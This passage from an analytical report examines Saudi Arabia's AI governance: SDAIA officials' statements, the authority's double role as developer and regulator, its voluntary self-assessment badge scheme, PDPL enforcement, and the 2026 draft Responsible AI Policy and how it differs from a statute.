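Officials also connect governance with public trust. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia leads AI governance on global stage* (2025) reports that Alghamdi told the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 that comprehensive governance could reduce risks and build trust. He added that the kingdom had published 65 AI-related policies in the OECD's database, which put it third after the United States and Britain. That total measures how much the government has written, and two months earlier he had himself advised the Riyadh forum to "minimize the declarations and focus more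 on actions".

Alhabib, SDAIA's senior adviser on AI governance, told Al-Eqtisadiah on 15 September 2026 that people fear what they do not know, and that learning about AI gradually, by using it, eases the fear. He described governance as the way to get the most from the technology while limiting its risks. This view suits guidance, which lets organisations start early and adjust as they learn. But early mistakes often harm people other than those learning from them. For example, a lender may learn from a new model that wrongly rejects a thousand applicants, but those applicants still lose their loans. Alhabib himself said that AI systems need clear controls on their permissions and limits.

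Khaled Al-Dhaher, the Saudi central bank's vice governor for supervision and technology, made a related case for early involvement by regulators at an innovation summit in Riyadh on 20 November 2025. He said that central banks increasingly need proactive "seeding" of innovation rather than traditional reactive oversight (Al-Dhaher, 2025, *Closing remarks*). His bank can take the risk of encouraging experiments because it also has supervisory powers over the firms that run them. SDAIA has no comparable power to back its AI Ethics Principles.

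### Official support for binding rules

Some official statements suggest support for legislation. At the AI summit in Seoul on 21–22 May 2024, Alghamdi said that a future built on open-source AI and open databases would require "effective governance, strong regulatory frameworks, and proactive international collaboration". He also called for strict data protection laws, as reported in Arab News' *SDAIA chief calls for strong legal frameworks to mitigate AI risks* (2024).

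Alghamdi's call for strict data protection laws is consistent with Saudi practice, because the kingdom has the PDPL. His call for strong regulatory frameworks is harder to reconcile with that practice. He did not ask for an AI statute, and a government could build a strong framework from binding rules for each sector. But he was writing about the risks of AI, many of which fall outside data protection. For example, a tool could give dangerous medical advice while handling every patient's record lawfully. Guidance without penalties is not a strong framework for such harms unless a health regulator or another authority enforces similar requirements.

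SDAIA's spokesman, Saeed Al-Shahrani, gave another sign that officials have not ruled out legislation. On 15 September 2026 he told Al-Eqtisadiah that the kingdom had moved beyond adopting AI and was now helping to develop the frameworks that govern it. He listed "policies and legislation" among the things SDAIA develops. The Arabic word for legislation, *tashri'at*, can cover regulations as well as statutes, so he was not necessarily announcing an AI law. Still, SDAIA does not seem to oppose binding rules in principle, especially since it has published a draft Responsible AI Policy that Access Partnership describes as a shift from broad principles to more structured expectations.

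### SDAIA's double role

SDAIA's combination of roles may also help explain the preference for guidance, though its officials do not give this as a reason. Fahd Al-Rabadi, head of SDAIA's National Data Management Office, told a conference in Shanghai in July 2024 that SDAIA oversees the regulation, development and management of AI in the kingdom, Saudi Gazette reported. An authority with all three tasks has to decide how far to restrict a technology it also wants people to adopt.

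The 2020 strategy shows the conflict in SDAIA's targets for investment and start-ups, which strict rules might reduce, at least in the short term. SDAIA's agencies also build and use AI systems, so it would have to apply any strict rule to its own products. Alghamdi told the Riyadh forum that new AI offices inside ministries would also balance innovation and regulation, which repeats the arrangement on a smaller scale.

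SDAIA treats this concentration of power as an advantage. In the strategy, it lists the kingdom's centralised data system among its strengths and says that few bodies anywhere have been given such strong powers. This argument has some merit, because staff who run AI systems know how those systems fail, and a single authority can send the same instructions to every ministry. A small separate regulator might lack both the expertise and the political weight to challenge a large government project.

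But expertise does not make an authority impartial. Suppose one of SDAIA's agencies built a government tool that ranks families for housing support. A family that believes the tool misused its data can complain to SDAIA under the PDPL, but SDAIA would then be investigating its own agency. The family could also ask a court for compensation. If the tool used the data lawfully but ranked the family unfairly, the PDPL might not help, and the AI Ethics Principles provide no appeal to an independent body. The government could keep SDAIA's expertise and still reduce the conflict of interest by sending such complaints to a separate panel with access to SDAIA's records and the power to order a correction. Guidance could describe such a panel, but the power to overrule a ministry would have to come from law.

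## Do organisations follow the guidance, and is it becoming binding?

SDAIA's main evidence that organisations follow its AI guidance comes from a voluntary badge scheme, which relies heavily on self-reporting. By December 2025 it had granted more than 50 accreditation certificates to AI companies. The draft Responsible AI Policy would make much of what the scheme encourages compulsory, but SDAIA had not adopted it by September 2026.

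### How an organisation earns a badge

Alghamdi outlined the scheme at the Riyadh forum in December 2024, and SDAIA's later announcements filled in the details:

1. **Registration.** The organisation signs up on SDAIA's National Data Governance Platform.
2. **Surveys.** It answers questions about its AI products and practices. The platform's self-assessment tool has 81 questions covering the seven ethics principles, each answered on a scale of 1 to 5, according to El Independiente's *Saudi Arabia shows leadership in AI ethics with online self-assessment tool* (2024).
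3. **Maturity level.** The organisation is placed on one of five levels: conscious, adoptive, committed, reliable or pioneer.
4. **Badge.** It receives a badge for that level, valid for one year, and may also receive a certificate as an accredited AI service provider.

The last two steps come from SDAIA's announcement in Zawya's *SDAIA grants accreditation certificate to AI service providers in Saudi Arabia*. The announcement calls the five levels risk categories, but their names describe maturity.

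It is less clear how the 81 self-assessment questions count towards the badge. Saudi Gazette's *Over 424,000 Saudis enroll in AI training as SDAIA scales national transformation* (2025) presents the self-assessment tool and the certification programme separately. The tool is open to public and private bodies, while the certificate is for private providers. Organisations can repeat the self-assessment as often as they like, so it may serve partly as practice for the badge.

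### How many organisations take part

SDAIA has announced awards in several rounds:

| Date | Awards |
|---|---|
| About October 2024 | Badges for 20 public and private organisations |
| January 2025 | Accreditation certificates for 40 service providers |
| By December 2025 | More than 50 certificates granted to AI companies |
| September 2026 | Badges for more than 20 companies |

Alghamdi gave the first figure. The second comes from Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA's National Data Management Office Director Awards AI Service Provider Accreditation Certificates*, and the third from Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia ranks 5th globally, first in Arab world* (2025). Arab News' *Companies, tech specialists, and global hackathon winners at Riyadh UNESCO forum* (2026) reports that SDAIA presented the most recent badges at UNESCO's ethics forum in Riyadh.

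These figures cannot be added together. Badges and certificates are different awards, and both last a year, so a company may appear in more than one round. The latest running total is "more than 50" certificates. If the total is just over 50, SDAIA granted only about a dozen in the eleven months after the first 40. Some of the 50 may have expired since.

Take-up looks small beside the number of organisations the guidance covers. More than 180 government entities use SDAIA's cloud service, according to Saudi Gazette. Even if the first 20 badge holders were all government bodies, they would make up at most a ninth of that group. Organisations without a badge may still follow the principles.

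### What a badge proves

A badge shows that an organisation registered, answered SDAIA's questions and reached a certain level. A company that works through the 81 questions may discover that nobody is responsible for monitoring its model, and its answers leave a record that SDAIA could later compare with the company's conduct.

But self-assessment can mislead even when everyone is honest. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. It tests the software every year for bias against women and gives itself 5 out of 5 for bias testing, but it has never thought to test for bias against older applicants. A questionnaire records only the score, while an outside auditor would ask to see the test results and notice that age was missing.

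A single level can also hide a serious weakness. If 12 of the 81 questions concerned fairness, a company could score 1 on all 12 and 5 on the other 69, and still average 4.4. The company would see the problem in the tool's report, but a customer who saw only a badge based on that average would not. SDAIA could prevent this by requiring a minimum score for each principle.

Middle East AI News' *SDAIA certifies 40 AI Service Providers in Saudi Arabia* reports that SDAIA awarded the first certificates less than a week after announcing the programme, to companies including Elm, Lucidya and Mozn, and describes the process as uncomplicated. Some of these companies may have begun earlier, since SDAIA was already running the badge scheme in 2024, but a week leaves little time to test 40 companies' products.

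SDAIA runs a stricter certification scheme for data protection. Under rules it issued in February 2026, a licensed third party assesses whether an organisation complies with the PDPL, according to Mondaq's *SDAIA introduces accreditation certificates for controllers and processors under the PDPL*. The assessment can take up to 90 business days. Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and AI Authority issued rules* (2026) explains that applicants must disclose earlier complaints and any violations SDAIA has identified, and must employ qualified legal and technical staff. SDAIA could apply the same model to high-risk AI systems and leave self-assessment for the rest.

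### Outside assessments

Saudi officials also cite international recognition, though most of it concerns the government's activity rather than organisations' compliance. UNESCO published a report on the kingdom's AI readiness in December 2024. It used UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, which covers a country's laws, society, economy, education and research, and technical infrastructure. Such an assessment can reveal a gap in national law or a shortage of skilled staff, but it does not test whether a particular bank or hospital follows SDAIA's principles.

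The assessment was also not fully independent of SDAIA. According to Okaz, the International Center for AI Research and Ethics in Riyadh prepared the report in partnership with UNESCO. The centre began as a unit inside SDAIA's National Center for AI. It has had its own legal personality and budget since 2023, and UNESCO sponsors it, but it was still assessing a system that SDAIA had largely designed. Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA President* reports that Alghamdi cited the study's praise for Saudi achievements, but that praise would be stronger evidence if the assessors had no connection to SDAIA.

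Alghamdi also often cites Saudi Arabia's third place in the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, which appears to be based on the number of policies rather than their effect. He first presented the ranking as recognition of the kingdom's regulatory efforts, but later tied it to the number of Saudi policies in the OECD's database. The OECD describes that database as a "living repository" of initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations.

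The entries also vary widely. Alongside national policies, the OECD now lists individual Saudi government tools, such as one that helps food and drug inspectors check products and another that examines images of medicines carried by travellers. Even a draft policy can have an entry, so the number of entries is a poor measure of the strength of regulation.

The accreditation scheme won an award in July 2026 at the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN-backed forum, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Saudi Arabia Wins Six WSIS 2026 Awards*. The awards honour technology projects that contribute to development. To show that the scheme works, SDAIA would need different evidence, such as a comparison of how often certified and uncertified systems make harmful errors.

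### How SDAIA enforces the PDPL

A committee appointed by SDAIA's president decides on warnings and fines under the PDPL, and organisations can challenge its decisions in court. Public prosecutors handle criminal cases.

It is uncertain how often SDAIA uses these powers. Websites such as AI in Arabia (2026) report 48 violation decisions in 2024 and 2025, but this figure is unconfirmed. Even if it is right, the total does not show whether any of the cases involved AI. A company that trained a chatbot on customers' messages without a lawful basis and one that emailed a customer list to the wrong person would each count as one decision.

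If SDAIA published a short summary of each decision, with the company's name removed where necessary, AI developers could learn which uses of personal data had led to fines. The public could also see whether the PDPL was restraining AI systems in practice.

### The draft Responsible AI Policy

SDAIA consulted on the draft Responsible AI Policy from 3 April to 3 May 2026 through Istitlaa, the government's consultation platform. According to Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Invites Public, Entities to Share Views on Responsible AI Policy Draft*, SDAIA described the approach as preventive, based on continuous assessment and clear roles. The draft covers government bodies, companies, non-profit organisations and individuals that develop, use or publish AI applications in the kingdom.

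Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, summarises its main duties:

- **Watermarks and tracking:** developers would have to put tamper-resistant watermarks in all AI outputs and add ways to track content.
- **Bias and interpretability:** they would have to draw on varied data sources to reduce bias, and build in features that help users understand a model's decisions.
- **Personal data:** operators would need new, explicit consent before using people's data for another purpose, including training a model.
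- **Security:** organisations would have to protect data at every stage, stress-test their systems continuously and set up ways to report incidents. Government bodies would have to notify SDAIA of serious incidents immediately and shut systems down as far as necessary to limit the harm.
- **Internal governance:** organisations would have to appoint a protection representative and a system evaluator, set up an AI office that reports to SDAIA, train staff, keep records and protect children from harm.
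- **Monitoring:** they would have to track risks in real time and submit regular safety reports on high-risk systems.

The draft also has four risk levels, but they would have much greater consequences than those in the ethics principles. The powers in the right-hand column below come from Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation* (2026) and its entry on registration:

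| Subject | AI Ethics Principles | Draft Responsible AI Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Optional | Compulsory for private AI providers and deployers, renewed yearly |
| High-risk systems | Conformity assessments, with few details | No release until SDAIA accredits safety reports and test results |
| Highest-risk systems | Not allowed, but no penalty | Release prohibited; SDAIA could order suspension |
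| Failure to comply | No badge | "Deterrent measures" against providers |

SDAIA would also publish a register classifying AI systems by risk, which could supply the examples of high-risk systems that the principles lack. A company with a recruitment tool could look up similar tools instead of choosing its own risk level. Access Partnership's *Saudi Arabia moves to operationalise responsible AI governance* (2026) adds that the draft includes audits of high-risk systems and ethics labels linked to maturity, so the compulsory system would keep something like the badges.

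Some of the duties, such as watermarking, would be hard to apply as summarised. A generated image can carry a hidden watermark in its pixels, but a spam filter's yes-or-no decision has no room for one, and a one-line chatbot reply has little. SDAIA could limit the watermarking duty to images, audio, video and longer texts, where a watermark is at least technically possible.

The consent rule could also make bias harder to reduce. A hospital that wanted to train a diagnostic tool on old patient records would have to ask those patients for consent again. If older patients replied less often, the tool would be trained mostly on younger patients' records and might perform worse for the people most likely to be ill. The final policy would need to explain how this rule fits with SDAIA's existing rules on secondary use of data.

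SDAIA would enforce the draft policy. Compliance would become mandatory first for large companies and organisations in high-risk sectors, which spares small businesses the initial cost. But a small company can build a dangerous medical tool, so the high-risk sectors would need to be defined broadly enough to cover such cases. SDAIA would also have to judge systems built by its own agencies, because the draft covers government bodies.

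The penalties are the least certain part. A suspension order could be costly for a company whose business depends on one system. "Deterrent measures" could range from a public warning to a ban on government contracts. Digital Policy Alert's summary mentions no fines or prison terms.

### How a binding policy differs from a statute

SDAIA could make many AI duties compulsory without an AI law, through a binding policy that rests on its existing powers. Such a policy could not go beyond SDAIA's mandate, whereas a statute can create new powers, offences and rights to compensation.

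That mandate, Cabinet Resolution 292, includes no power to fine. Gowling WLG notes that SDAIA issued its voluntary National AI Risk Management Framework under the same resolution. The resolution can thus support both voluntary and compulsory documents, which differ in what they require and in what SDAIA can lawfully do to those who refuse.

If SDAIA ordered a company to suspend a loan-scoring system under the new policy and the company went to court, SDAIA might have to show that its general mandate allowed it to stop a private business from using its own software. If it were enforcing the PDPL, it could rely on penalties set out in that statute. Clear backing from the Cabinet or a royal decree would give an order under the policy a stronger legal basis.

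The difference would also matter to people harmed by AI. A policy could require a bank to test its loan model for bias, but an applicant whom the model wrongly rejected might still have no right to compensation like the one in the PDPL.

### Status of the draft

The OECD added the policy to its database on 8 September 2026. OECD's *Responsible AI Policy* (2026) classifies it as a binding regulation but gives its status as "proposed or under development". Both labels can be correct if "binding" describes the policy once adopted. According to the entry, supporting regulations, standards and compliance mechanisms are expected to make the policy more enforceable. This suggests that the first version may not settle how every duty will be enforced.

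Although the policy is unfinished, the entry reports early results, including greater awareness of AI governance, which it says are measured through surveys and maturity assessments. These results more likely reflect SDAIA's earlier work than a policy that nobody yet has to follow. If SDAIA keeps relying on surveys after the policy is adopted, the binding regime will have the same weaknesses as the badge scheme.

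There is no sign that SDAIA has adopted the policy since the OECD published its entry. Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Responsible AI Policy* (2026) lists the stage after the consultation closed as "processing consultation", with no adoption date. Saudi regulators have continued to issue voluntary guidance. In July 2026 the Communications, Space and Technology Commission published a guide to AI adoption for technology companies. The Commission describes the guide as non-binding but reminds companies that they must still comply with the relevant laws and regulations.
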